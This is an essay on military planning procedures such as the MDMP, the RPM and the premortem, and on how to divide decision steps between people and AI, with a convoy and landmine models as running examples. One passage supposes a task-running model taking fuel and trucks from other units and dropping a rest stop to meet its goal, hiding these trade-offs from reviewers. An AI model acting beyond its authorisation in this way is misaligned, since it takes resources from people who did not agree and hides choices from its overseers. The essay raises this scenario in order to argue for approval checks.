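Because nobody compares the plan with a rival, the procedure depends on tests that can reject it. Yet Schmitt and Klein never saw a wargame invalidate a plan. They attribute this to earlier analysis, which they say had already removed the bad plans, so the wargame served mainly as a rehearsal. They may be right, but officers may also be reluctant to tell commanders that their own ideas don't work. Aldag and Fuller describe an experiment on open and closed leaders in which student teams produced fewer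 solutions when the leader pressed for one. A procedure in which the commander speaks first carries the same risk.

### The premortem

The *premortem* is Klein's remedy for this. The leader tells the staff to imagine that some weeks have passed and the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes separately writing down why it failed. They read out their reasons in turn, and the staff changes the plan to address the most serious ones.

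For the convoy, a driver might write that the trucks reached the bridge after dark because loading took three hours longer than planned. A medic might write that the only ambulance was at the back of the column when the second truck was hit. Raising either worry in an ordinary meeting would have meant criticising a plan that the commander liked. In a premortem, the commander has already said that the plan failed, so the junior people only have to explain why. Everyone also writes before anyone speaks, so the first person to speak doesn't influence what the others write.

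In a 2003 trial of the RPM at Fort Leavenworth, the staff could skip the premortem but held one in every planning round and kept moving it earlier. Most participants found it useful. The trial did not measure whether the faults they listed were the ones that would have mattered, or whether the plans improved. Still, a premortem takes perhaps 15 minutes and works with any planning procedure, including the full MDMP.

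The trial's staff also used a "commander's interview", in which staff members and subordinate commanders question the commander about the reasons for the base plan. This addresses a different weakness of the RPM. When one person devises the plan quickly, the others may carry it out without understanding the reasons for it, and so may not notice when those reasons no longer apply.

### Planning Under Time Pressure

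Thunholm built on the RPM but was more worried about human error. The Swedish Army's procedure at the time had 21 steps, and training focused on developing at least three detailed options. Thunholm thought officers spent too little time understanding the situation and too much describing alternatives that could not capture how a battle would develop, since each side responds to what the other has just done.

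*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) presents the replacement, PUT, as three questions. The first is what the force must accomplish. The staff answers by drawing the desired end situation on a map overlay. The second is how the force could accomplish this. The staff assesses the situation, sketches some rough concepts and sets criteria for success. The third is how the force will accomplish it. The staff develops one concept into a credible plan, simulates it, fixes the weaknesses this reveals and asks the commander to decide. After the decision, the staff prepares for what might go wrong and issues detailed orders only for the first part of the plan.

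PUT keeps a little of the comparison that the RPM drops, at the stage when adding an option takes only a sketch. The convoy's staff might draw the two roads and the river on one sheet and discard two of the three options in ten minutes. A shorter version, Quick PUT, leaves out the sketches.

PUT also treats uncertainty differently from decision analysis. The staff has to list what it doesn't know, but Thunholm chose not to have officers assign probabilities to these unknowns, reasoning that they generally lack the experience to do so meaningfully. That was reasonable when the probabilities had to come from the officers themselves.

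### What the tests measured

Thunholm ran two experiments that compared PUT with the Swedish Army's procedure. Planners reached decisions significantly faster with PUT. On average, those decisions were as good as the ones made with the Army's procedure in the first experiment and better in the second. The planners also felt more confident and less pressed for time with PUT, and rated it 5.1 as a model for realistic conditions, compared with 2.7 for the Army's procedure.

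Thunholm compared division-level planning groups and found that those using an alternative to the army's procedure planned about 20 per cent faster. If that means they did a fifth more planning in the same time, a twelve-hour job would take them ten hours. Their plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while groups using the army's procedure kept closer to standard templates.

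These results favour PUT, but Thunholm designed both the model and the tests. Thunholm's 2006 summary also omits the number of groups and their quality scores, so readers can't tell how large a loss of quality the first experiment might have missed. In 2000, Thunholm wrote that nobody had agreed on what makes a tactical decision good, and proposed six criteria on subjective grounds. These included the time taken to decide and originality. A fast procedure that encourages bold plans will do well on such a scale, but it might do less well on one that gave most weight to avoiding losses.

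The Fort Leavenworth trial of 2003 is weaker evidence about speed. An Army laboratory there formed a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers and trained it in the RPM for two days. The staff then spent five days on planning exercises, most of them variations on an attack and the last a stability and support operation. Researchers watched, handed out questionnaires and interviewed the main participants.

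Participants estimated that planning with the RPM took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP would have. They had just used the RPM and were comparing it with the MDMP from memory, so this is not a measured difference between two staffs. Klein, Schmitt and Thunholm, all proponents of the RPM, helped to write the trial's manual and report its results.

The trial is more informative about how the procedure feels to use. Many participants said they were only doing what they always did. When new orders forced drastic changes, they replanned without the usual reluctance to abandon finished work. But they noticed that they tended to rush through mission analysis to get to the plan. They compensated by going back to MDMP habits such as listing the tasks and assumptions. Some worried that a commander in battle would be too busy to lead the planning, so the deputy commander led it in the next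 round.

The experiment most often useful to the other side came from the Army's own research institute. In *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992) asked 14 two-officer teams to choose a course of action for a division's attack and justify the choice. Four teams could work however they liked. Five had to follow nine steps, with worksheets, based on the standard estimate, the procedure the Army then taught. The other five followed the same steps with the help of a computer. The researchers scored the teams against a solution that a panel of experts had spent months preparing.

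Teams with a structured procedure, on paper or on the computer, gave significantly better justifications than teams without one. The teams without a procedure left out steps, repeated others and were less objective. Several looked through the standard training material, apparently hoping to find a procedure there. Using the computer did not improve quality further, but it prevented arithmetic errors, and every team working on paper made at least one.

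This is decent evidence that structure helps two officers explain a choice. It does not show that the MDMP works better than the RPM, since no team had a commander who named a base plan, and the free teams had no procedure rather than a faster one. A worksheet that lists the factors to consider may also produce a fuller justification without improving the choice.

Other findings from the same experiment support the critics. The Army's training material told officers not to choose until they had evaluated every option separately, but 13 of the 14 teams reached a conclusion before then. In Sweden, Thunholm found that 90 per cent of planners also committed themselves earlier than the procedure allowed. The pattern is probably real, because both a critic of the traditional procedure and researchers working for an army that taught it found it. Committing early also seems less harmful than the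 manuals implied, because five of the American teams later switched to another option.

The comparison step worked poorly. The objective factors hardly separated the two options, and Fallesen and colleagues noticed that teams seemed to adjust the subjective scores until the total favored the option they already preferred. Looking for a reason one option would fail worked better. This is similar to a premortem, and a staff can do it with one plan or several.

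### The case for keeping the MDMP

Army writers who defend the MDMP mostly concede that staffs do it poorly. Fallesen's *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* lists failures to generate alternatives, missing evaluations and inadequate wargaming. Three decades later, *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually prepare the plan the commander asked for "with two throwaways". The convoy's staff could do this by adding a route across a minefield and another through a flooded river, which would leave only one usable option out of three.

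Defenders of the military decision-making process (MDMP) recommend more practice. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, calls the process proven but says that it needs a staff that has mastered it and a commander who takes part. Kuczynski cites observers at the Army's training centres, who consistently see better results from headquarters that trained in the MDMP beforehand. Those headquarters may have been better prepared in general, and none had trained as hard in a rival procedure.

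Barton (2025) argues in *MDMP & Risk* that the process is mainly a way to reduce risk, and recalls two commanders who berated their staffs over a carelessly presented problem statement. If Barton is right, a trial that measures hours saved misses most of the procedure's purpose. The rushed mission analysis at Fort Leavenworth would then be a serious problem, because a staff that skips the list of assumptions to save twenty minutes may never ask about the bridge.

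A shared procedure is also useful for reasons other than the quality of the decisions it produces. Thunholm, though a critic, notes that it serves as a checklist of past experience and lets any trained officer join an unfamiliar staff and take part without long preparation. This matters most where people are inexperienced. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, writes that many battalion planners are young and that even the officers who lead them have probably had little practice at running the MDMP. Relying on recognition would be a poor choice for a staff with so little experience.

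The two sides disagree most directly about handovers. Schmitt and Klein saw much of the planners' understanding disappear when one section passed a plan to another for execution, and they wanted the same people to do both. Harrell wants a handover, face to face over a map, because a new team asks questions that the first has stopped asking after days on the same problem. Both effects are plausible. Any handover loses some understanding, so it is worthwhile only if the receiving team has the time and standing to object. Harrell says the typical handover is a file dropped in a shared folder. That method loses understanding without prompting the new team to question the plan.

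### Choosing a procedure

The time available is the first limit on which procedure a staff can use. The staff can count back from when the trucks must leave, reserve two thirds of that time for the drivers and escorts, and see which procedure fits into the rest. If it has days, it can complete the MDMP. If it has several hours, PUT or the RPM is more realistic than an MDMP in which every step is rushed.

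Once a convoy is on the road, its leader already has an order and must decide whether to depart from it. The Army's rapid decision-making and synchronization process is meant for this situation. The leader compares the situation with the order, decides whether a change is necessary, develops one course of action, checks it and carries it out. Harrell stresses that this procedure builds on an existing order and can't replace the planning behind that order. For example, a convoy leader who has to turn back at a junction will do much better if someone has already worked out where the trucks can turn.

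The second consideration is whether the situation is familiar. A feeling of familiarity is not enough to establish this, so it helps to ask the commander which earlier cases the situation resembles and how anyone found out whether the decisions made then were right. A commander who has moved food along these roads all winter can probably name a good base plan for loading, spacing and timing, but may have no useful instinct about mines and should treat that part of the plan as new.

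The RPM's proponents object that an unfamiliar situation does not justify comparing several options, because a staff that misunderstands the problem will produce three bad plans as easily as one. They would rather spend the time understanding the situation. Their objection is fair for three detailed plans but less convincing for three sketches, which take little time and may reveal that the commander's first idea suits a different problem. None of the experiments compared the procedures separately on familiar and unfamiliar missions, so this remains a matter of judgement.

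The RPM best suits an experienced commander with a young staff, because the plan comes from the person most likely to have a good one and the premortem gives the others a way to object. When the commander is new and the staff is experienced, it makes more sense for the staff to develop options and the commander to question them, as in the MDMP. The deputy or an engineer who knows the roads could also propose the base plan.

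The hardest case is a new commander with an hour to solve an unfamiliar problem. No procedure fully makes up for these disadvantages, but the staff can still sketch two or three plans, hold a short premortem on the favourite, and give extra weight to the plan that is easiest to reverse. For the convoy, that plan might be to drive as far as the last village before the suspected stretch and wait there for the engineers.

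## Which steps go to people and which to machines

The MDMP and its faster alternatives divide planning between a commander and a staff. A headquarters that uses models to estimate risks and draft routes must also divide the work between people and software. Most proposals give machines much of the information-handling and leave people to decide what matters. Several of these proposals assume that a staff can confine its values to one step of a decision, which is only partly true.

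### Proposals for dividing a decision

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), argue that a decision consists of steps that can be divided between people and machines. They therefore call the common question of whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices a false dichotomy. The four steps they name are listing the alternatives, defining the possible results, estimating how likely each result is under each alternative, and making *value trade-offs*, which put gains and losses on a single scale so that someone can compare them. After that, only the expected-utility calculation remains.

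Under this proposal, machines would mainly handle the alternatives, results and probabilities, and only people would make the trade-offs. For a convoy, software would list routes and departure times, describe what could happen on each, such as a late arrival or a mine strike, and estimate how likely each outcome is. The commander would decide how much a day's delay matters compared with a driver's life. People would still help with the earlier steps, because software needs assumptions and a starting point to generate alternatives.

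The case for machines is strongest for estimating probabilities. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they remember examples, so a staff that lost a truck last week will probably overrate the danger this week. People are also bad at combining probabilities. If a road has ten stretches, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of holding a mine, the chance of at least one mine is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. DeWees and colleagues would let people make only marginal corrections to an estimate when the training data was unrepresentative. That limit seems too strict. If all the records date from the dry season and a flood has since shifted the mines, the staff may have good reason to set the estimate aside.

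Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Their argument starts from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Similarly, when machines make prediction easier, demand for human judgement rises, because someone has to decide what each predicted result is worth. How far a machine can take over a task depends on the available data and the difficulty of the judgement. Their table has four cells, and the convoy examples below are additions to their own.

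| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation has the advantage. Their example is logistics and administration. For the convoy: forecasting how much fuel the trucks will use | Automation is risky. Their example is targeting error. For the convoy: software that opens or closes roads automatically on the basis of three old mine reports |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work as a team. Their example is intelligence and planning. For the convoy: sorting hundreds of patrol reports to plan a route that several villages must accept | People have the advantage. Their example is strategy and command. For the convoy: deciding whether to negotiate passage with an armed group that nobody has dealt with before |

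The top right cell is probably the easiest to misjudge, since a clear goal makes a task look ready for automation. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) stresses that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgement that make prediction useful.

A task can also move from one cell to another. The staff may have hundreds of recent reports on the northern road, but if the front line shifts, those reports no longer describe current conditions. An organisation can move a task deliberately by writing rules that define the judgement. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that armed forces adopting AI are likely to institutionalise their processes further to make it work, which can lead to unmanageable administrative complexity.

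An older paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), treats acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out as separate steps, each of which can have a different level of automation. At the lowest level a person does everything. At a middle level the computer suggests an action, at a higher level it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at the highest level it acts without consulting anyone. A headquarters could have drones photograph the road automatically and software estimate the danger, while people choose the route and drive the trucks.

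This scheme lets people and machines share a step, which is closer to how staffs use software. Parasuraman and his co-authors also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An engineer who used to walk the road and now reads scores off a map may gradually lose the knowledge needed to doubt the scores. Jamieson and Skraaning, later replying to a critique by David Kaber, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scheme is therefore safer for specifying a design than for predicting how a tired staff will use it.

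Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, use the MDMP as their framework and argue that each of its seven steps lends itself to automation. Their examples mostly concern analysing the mission and developing and wargaming plans. These include software that analyses terrain, a three-dimensional view of a course of action, help for wargamers in understanding an opponent's likely perceptions, and sensors that detect when a planner's attention wanders. They give no specific example for comparing the finished plans, approving one or writing the order, so their evidence does not support the claim for all seven steps.

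Meerveld and colleagues argue mainly that unaided staffs make mistakes too. Planners who receive an initial list of good locations, for example, tend to stay close to it. The researchers conclude that ignoring tools that could reduce such errors would be irresponsible, because soldiers and civilians bear the risk. This is a fair objection to treating the manual process as the safe default, but it doesn't settle which steps a particular tool should take over. The researchers also warn that models learn from past human decisions and can inherit their biases.

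In a 2024 concept note for the UK government, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle describe a similar partnership in which people supply context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. But a recommendation, like any ranking, already depends on some measure of what is better.

### Values in the earlier steps

Developers build some value judgements into a model before the staff sees it. To train a model on mine records, for example, they have to decide what counts as a positive case. Suppose they have records for 1,000 stretches of road. Engineers found anti-vehicle mines on 50 of them and only anti-personnel mines on another 40. Villagers reported something suspicious on a further 110, but nobody checked those reports. The share of positive cases is 5 per cent if the developers count only anti-vehicle mines, 9 per cent if they count all confirmed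 mines, and 20 per cent if they also include the unchecked reports.

The narrow definition, which leaves out anti-personnel mines, may suit a developer who is thinking about trucks. But people from the villages will walk along the verge to meet a food convoy, and those mines can kill them. By using this definition, the developer has decided whose safety the score covers, perhaps without noticing.

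A model can give too much weight to whatever is easiest to count. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* cites the "body count" that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam, and warns that AI can leave out moral, human and contextual factors. For example, a model that plans food relief by maximising the tonnes delivered will favour large towns on good roads, even if people in a mountain village are closer to starving.

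Developers also choose how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training. Suppose they compare two versions of a model on 1,000 stretches of road, of which 50 are mined. Version A marks every stretch as clear, so it makes 50 errors and is right 95 per cent of the time. Version B finds 45 of the 50 mined stretches but also marks 155 clear ones as mined, so it makes 160 errors and is right 84 per cent of the time. A developer who penalises all errors equally will choose version A, even though it finds no mines. Version B is better only if a missed mine counts for more than about 3.4 false alarms, so the developer has to weigh drivers' lives against wasted time. A model that returns probabilities instead of labels can leave more of this choice to the staff, who can weigh the errors themselves afterwards.

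Drawing up the list of options also requires value judgments. If a journey has five legs with three possible roads for each, and the convoy can leave at four times, there are 3⁵ × 4 = 972 plans. The staff will look at perhaps three. Software can pick those three only by scoring the plans, so the list reflects trade-offs before the commander makes any. DeWees and colleagues ask for the "relevant" results of each alternative, and deciding which results are relevant is also a value judgment. If nobody lists damage to the crops beside the farm track, it gets no probability and no weight in the decision.

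Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents a recommendation can also incline people to accept it, and cite work on framing by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their best-known experiment, published in 1981, people chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 of 600 people, 72 per cent preferred it, but only 22 per cent did when the same result was described as 400 deaths. The designer of a route screen may therefore influence which route people choose by opening with "95 per cent clear" rather than "5 per cent mined".

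Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving elements of judgement deeper into the system. Ideally, users hand over technical and tactical details to the system and spend more time on higher-level choices. The definition of a mine seems to be one of those details.

Prediction and judgement are different, and a staff that lets its hopes change its estimate of the danger has made a mistake. Separating the two works fairly well for answering a precise question, but much less well for choosing the question, the options and the harms to include. DeWees and colleagues assign those choices mainly to machines.

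### Approving values in advance

Defenders of the division can accept these examples and reply that people can make the choices openly before anyone uses the system. DeWees and colleagues provide for some of this. They want developers to show that the lists and estimates are not biased towards wanton destruction, and commanders to insist on being able to adjust the value inputs, for instance by scoring outcomes in points. Developers could offer commanders realistic hypothetical choices to check whether the scores match what the commanders care about. Once the trade-offs are set, the system can act at machine speed, and subordinates can follow the commander's values even when they can't reach the commander.

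For the convoy, a commander and an engineer could agree in advance that every explosive object counts as a positive, that one missed mine is as bad as twenty false alarms, and that the software must always list a river route. They could also require the screen to show the chance of a strike before the travel time. People could then challenge these choices, which is clearly better than leaving them inside the model.

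Goldfarb and Lindsay explain that if people can define precisely the conditions for an action, one judgement can cover many cases, which encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top. Some medical diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer could specify it in advance. The right treatment for diabetes or depression depends much more on the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. Similarly, people can set a rule in advance for which objects count as mines. Whether the convoy should stop for wounded civilians when the town ahead has one day of food left depends more on the circumstances, so a person has to judge it at the time.

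The first practical obstacle is that a headquarters usually receives a finished model, so a commander who disagrees with its definition of a mine may be able to reject the model but not to change the definition in time. The second is that approval takes attention. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete. A commander running short of it can make fewer decisions, hand parts of the analysis to an opaque system, or rest, which according to the paper is sometimes the sound operational decision.

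That is a reasonable argument for delegation, but it also means that a commander can usefully approve only so much. A commander given forty settings at midnight may sign them all without thinking about any. It would be better for engineers, logistics officers and lawyers to examine most of the settings before the unit deploys, and for the commander to see the few that trade one group's safety against another's. Advance approval deals well with hidden values if the people approving them have time and can say no, but it can't deal with a trade-off that nobody foresaw.

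### Models that draft plans and carry out tasks

The proposals from 2020 and 2021 describe AI mainly as a way to make predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay counted nearly all of AI's impressive achievements up to then as successes of prediction, including route planning, translation and winning at Go. By 2026, language models were drafting complete plans, generating arguments for them and carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It is unclear whether "prediction" still covers this work.

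A language model predicts in a statistical sense. It generates text by repeatedly producing a plausible next piece of a word or sentence, and Wood and colleagues describe its output in this way. But defining the machine's role as prediction now leaves much less of the work to people, because a plan that a model produces by prediction still involves a trade-off between danger and delay.

Given a record of 200 of a commander's earlier choices between speed and safety, a model might predict the next one quite accurately. The prediction will be wrong if the commander has since had two drivers killed and become more cautious. Even a correct prediction has no authority, just as an aide who knows the commander's mind still has to ask before sending the trucks.

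Letting a model carry out tasks raises a harder problem, because it makes choices between the points where a person checks its work. Suppose the staff tells a model with access to its planning software to get the food to the town by Friday. The model may book fuel that a field hospital also wants, take two trucks from another unit and drop a rest stop to save an hour. Each action serves the goal but puts some people's interests ahead of others'. An officer who reviews only the final route will see none of these trade-offs. The staff could let the model gather information and draft requests freely but require approval before it takes anything from another unit, which would fit the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues.

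When a model generates arguments for its plan, the plan also becomes harder to check. *From Reliability to Fit* accepts reliability as a standard for models that classify objects, because an operator can in principle verify an identification and retrain the model if it is wrong. It treats language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning as a different challenge. An engineer can dig where the image model marked a mine to check whether one is there. A staff has no comparable way to check whether a plan gives the right weight to the drivers and the town, and a fluent defence of the northern road may persuade them whether or not that road is safe.

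Georgia Tech (2022) quotes Lindsay asking when people will automate judgement, and whether some components of it resist automation. The models of 2026 have weakened the claim that software can't produce something that works like judgement, but not the claim that someone with the authority to make trade-offs between people's lives should make them. The case for keeping people in charge of values now rests mostly on that second claim, which would still hold if the model's trade-offs were wise.

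### Naming the kind of system

These arguments apply to some systems much more than to others. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues survey military systems and conclude that a criticism of one type may not apply to another. Facial recognition software may make more errors for some ethnic groups. Software that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech does not use appearance, but it may misinterpret a harmless local expression as suspicious if it was trained on too little of the dialect.

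The risks of using a language model can depend on whether it retrieves text or writes it. The US Defense Department's GAMECHANGER application mainly helps staff find the policy documents that apply to a task. Wood and colleagues think it avoids many of the usual problems with language models because it mostly retrieves text instead of writing it. A model that summarises the same policies might replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym and so change what the rule permits.

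An officer who calls an AI product reliable or unreliable often has to say for which task. GenAI.mil, for example, launched with Google's Gemini for Government, and its suggested uses ranged from drafting correspondence to analysing drone footage, according to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026).

For the convoy, a useful description would name the model's type and its job.

| System and job | A criticism that applies | A criticism that mostly doesn't |
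|---|---|---|
| Image model that labels disturbed earth | It may fail on soil unlike the soil in its training images | It may invent a source |
| Maintenance model that predicts truck breakdowns | Its records may leave out trucks that were destroyed, and so the worst failures | Its fluent prose may persuade people |
| Language model that drafts the movement order | It may include a bridge that doesn't exist, or a trade-off nobody chose | It may confuse a mine with a buried pipe in a photograph |
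| Rule that flags roads without a recent inspection | Thirty days may be the wrong limit | Nobody can see why it raised an alert |

DeWees and colleagues have good reasons to prefer statistical estimates to human guesses about probability. But those reasons don't show that a language model will produce a better list of routes, or that a probability it gives in conversation is as reliable as one from a model that developers have tested on mine records.

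Some criticisms apply widely. Every system in the table, including the thirty-day rule, contains somebody's choice about what to count. Wood and colleagues also note that the same mistake can have far more serious consequences in a system that recommends actions than in one that analyses intelligence. For example, a false "clear" on a background map may do no harm for months, but it can kill a driver if it affects tonight's route.

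### Who has authority and who answers for the result

Because the whole process involves value judgments, a headquarters can't keep it under human control just by reserving one step for people. It can still decide who has authority over each important choice, whether a person or a machine does the work. The commander might decide how to weigh delay against danger, the chief engineer might decide what counts as a mine for this trip, and the logistics officer might decide what the planning model may take from other units.

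DeWees and colleagues argue that a decision-maker is ethically responsible as long as the trade-offs can be traced to that person. They expect commanders to record statements accepting a stated risk to a subordinate's life. Such a record makes it harder to pretend that the software made the decision. But it covers only the trade-offs that someone wrote down, and a commander who accepted a 5 per cent risk may not have known that the figure excluded anti-personnel mines.

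The UK concept note says it is unclear who is responsible for an AI model's errors, and asks how far back in the development chain the blame would lie after a catastrophe. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as spread over many places and networked systems, and cautions against treating this as a simple problem to solve. A chart of named officers may therefore misrepresent who shaped a decision.

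That is a reason to treat authority and blame separately. US Army doctrine makes the commander accountable for the command's actions, and using a model does not change that. The commander's accountability doesn't excuse a developer who hid the narrow definition of a mine, or an operator who knew the camera lens was dirty and told nobody. It is also unfair to blame an officer for a setting the officer could not see or change.

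A staff can check how it has divided steps between people and machines by asking who could have stopped each choice. This check is separate from any legal requirement for human judgement. If nobody in the headquarters can change the model's definition of a mine, the chief engineer needs the authority to reject its scores for any road where villagers will be walking beside the trucks.

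## Checking that a model fits the question and reading its output

An engineer with the authority to reject a model's scores also needs a way to decide when to reject them. The engineer can ask first whether the model predicts what the staff needs to know or only something related, then whether anyone has tested it in conditions similar to the current ones, and then what its score means. The order matters because even a very accurate score is of little use if it measures something else.

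*AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Probasco, Toner and colleagues, gives commanders a list of things to look for in three areas: scope, data and human-machine interaction. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in April 2025. The convoy examples below are not from the paper.

| Area | What to look for | In the convoy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Context shifts | The model learned from dry-season images, and it has rained for a week |
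| Scope | Predictions about people, who follow no known physical laws | It is harder to forecast where someone will lay mines than when the river will flood |
| Scope | Flexible systems with no clear limits | An officer asks a chatbot meant for summarising reports which road is safe |
| Scope | Uncertainty that no data can remove | A minelayer has not yet decided which road to use tonight |
| Data | Quality | Some patrols recorded mines to the nearest metre, others to the nearest village |
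| Data | Skew | There are many records near the base and few beyond it |
| Data | Scarcity | The northern road has had six mine strikes in two years |
| Human-machine interaction | False expectations of language models | A drafted route comes with invented reasons |
| Human-machine interaction | Human biases | An officer who already prefers the northern road accepts its low score without question |
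| Human-machine interaction | Organisational biases | The headquarters gives the engineers less time because the software is fast |

The framework sets no pass marks. Probasco and colleagues surveyed systems that companies and governments advertise, and they lacked exact information about how the systems work internally. A staff can use their list to decide what to ask but needs measurements to judge the answers.

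### Does the model answer the staff's question?

The commander wants to know whether loaded trucks can use the northern road without hitting a mine. No dataset records that, so developers train a model on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants to know. An obvious one is whether anyone has reported a mine or an explosion on the road.

Land with no reported mines may be clear, or it may have mines that nobody has found. In *RELand*, Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier models of mine risk for ignoring this difference. They built a model for Colombia using 15 municipalities that deminers had inspected and declared free of mines. They divided the land into squares 500 metres wide and counted a square as positive if it overlapped a confirmed hazardous area or a place where the deminers had found mines, and as negative otherwise. The model used old reports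 of mines as one of its inputs and was not trained to predict them.

Old reports still help predict where mines are. In tests of several models that used only the distance to the nearest past event, the best one ranked a mined square above a clear one about 87 per cent of the time. But such models could not find any mines in areas without recorded events, and a staff that saw only the 87 per cent figure would not know this.

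Even the better definition doesn't match the commander's question, because a square can be positive for a mine in a field 300 metres from the road. The Colombian data are also about anti-personnel mines, so a low score gives little information about the anti-vehicle mines that could destroy a truck.

Mine detection from camera images also relies on a proxy, visible resemblance to a mine. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for two types of small anti-personnel mine lying on the surface. If such software marks nothing on a road, it has found no visible object that resembles either type, but the road could still hold a buried anti-vehicle mine.

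A language model can answer a request correctly as worded and still miss the question the staff meant to ask. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Two of its answers were correct only because the problem list had accidentally left out some conditions, so they did not solve the problems mathematicians had posed. Similarly, a staff that asks for the fastest route "avoiding all recorded mines" may get a road that nobody has surveyed for mines.

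A staff can find such gaps by writing its own question next to the model's definition of a positive case. For example, the question might be "Can ten loaded trucks drive this road on Thursday?" and the definition "Deminers found an anti-personnel mine in this 500-metre square." The comparison shows that someone still has to find out about anti-vehicle mines and where the road runs within the square. If the developer can't supply a definition, the staff doesn't know what the score measures.

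### Was it tested in conditions like these?

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. CSET's framework gives the example of models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. It also shows overhead images of floods in Houston, Russia and Germany. The landscapes look so different that a model trained on the Houston images might not recognise flooded buildings in the other two places.

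Lekhak and colleagues measured how well mine-detection software works on images unlike those it was trained on. They trained 35 versions on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States with different slopes, camera angles and distances. Their main score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more mines and raises fewer false alarms. All 35 versions did worse on the American images. Five versions of a detector called YOLOv8 averaged 87.5 on the Italian images and 42.9 on the American ones.

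The best detector on the Italian images, a small version of YOLOv12, was not the best on the American ones. It scored 90.8 on the Italian images, but most YOLO detectors scored below about 53 on the American images. RF-DETR-Large fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. A staff that chose a detector by its score on the Italian images would therefore have chosen badly for the American ones. Even RF-DETR-Large found only about two thirds of the mines in the American images.

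A low score can also result from errors in the test labels. The dataset's original labels missed some mines, put boxes in the wrong places and swapped the names of the two mine types in the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues scored the same YOLOv8 detections on the Italian test images against the original labels and then against corrected ones, the average score rose from 43.0 to 87.5. A headquarters reading a test report should therefore ask who checked the labels.

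It should also ask how the developers separated the test data from the training data. Mines tend to occur in clusters, so neighbouring squares on a map resemble each other. If developers pick test squares at random, the model will have trained on many of their neighbours and will look better than it is. Dulce Rubio and colleagues held back one whole municipality at a time for testing, because deminers also work municipality by municipality. They also tested a model built in one part of Colombia on municipalities in another.

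*AMLID* (2025), a collection of drone images of 21 mine types, lists conditions that affect what colour and heat cameras can detect: the temperature difference between air and ground, the time of day, the light, the soil and the season. The convoy's staff could compare the conditions in the test report with today's. A mismatch is a good reason for a local trial, though it doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose. Engineers could lay ten inert mines beside a road they have already cleared and fly the drone over it. If the model finds two, the staff should stop using it. If it finds nine, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent.

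An opponent can also create a shift deliberately. A minelayer who learns about the convoy's software can choose places where the camera's view is poor, scatter scrap to cause false alarms, or spread false reports of mines. The model's average performance in past tests is then a poor guide, because the opponent looks for the cases in which it does worst. The staff needs evidence that is harder to manipulate, such as a foot patrol that picks its own places to check. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may be used, and that they be able to withdraw it when conditions change. For the convoy, they might allow the model only on dry gravel roads in daylight, and withdraw it at the first heavy rain or sign of tampering.

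A model may give no warning when its output is unreliable. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares a trained model to a curve drawn through data points. Where the points are far apart, the curve still gives a value, even though little evidence supports it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) applies one method for detecting this problem to images of mines and other unexploded weapons. The software analyses the same image many times with random parts of the model switched off, and widely varying answers are a sign that the result is unreliable. The method flagged noisy and deliberately misleading images, but only in a simulated dataset, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real road.

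### What the score means

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain.

A score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. Developers may have trained the model mainly to rank dangerous places above safe ones, which it can do even if every score is far too high. When Dulce Rubio and colleagues changed the training of some simpler models to improve their rankings, the new method tended to produce extremely confident probabilities.

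Khaitan and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave 87 open problems an average 62 per cent chance of success, then solved nine of them, or 10 per cent. Yet a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time, and the 17 problems with the highest estimates included four of the nine successes. The estimates would have been useful for choosing which problems to try first but very misleading as probabilities.

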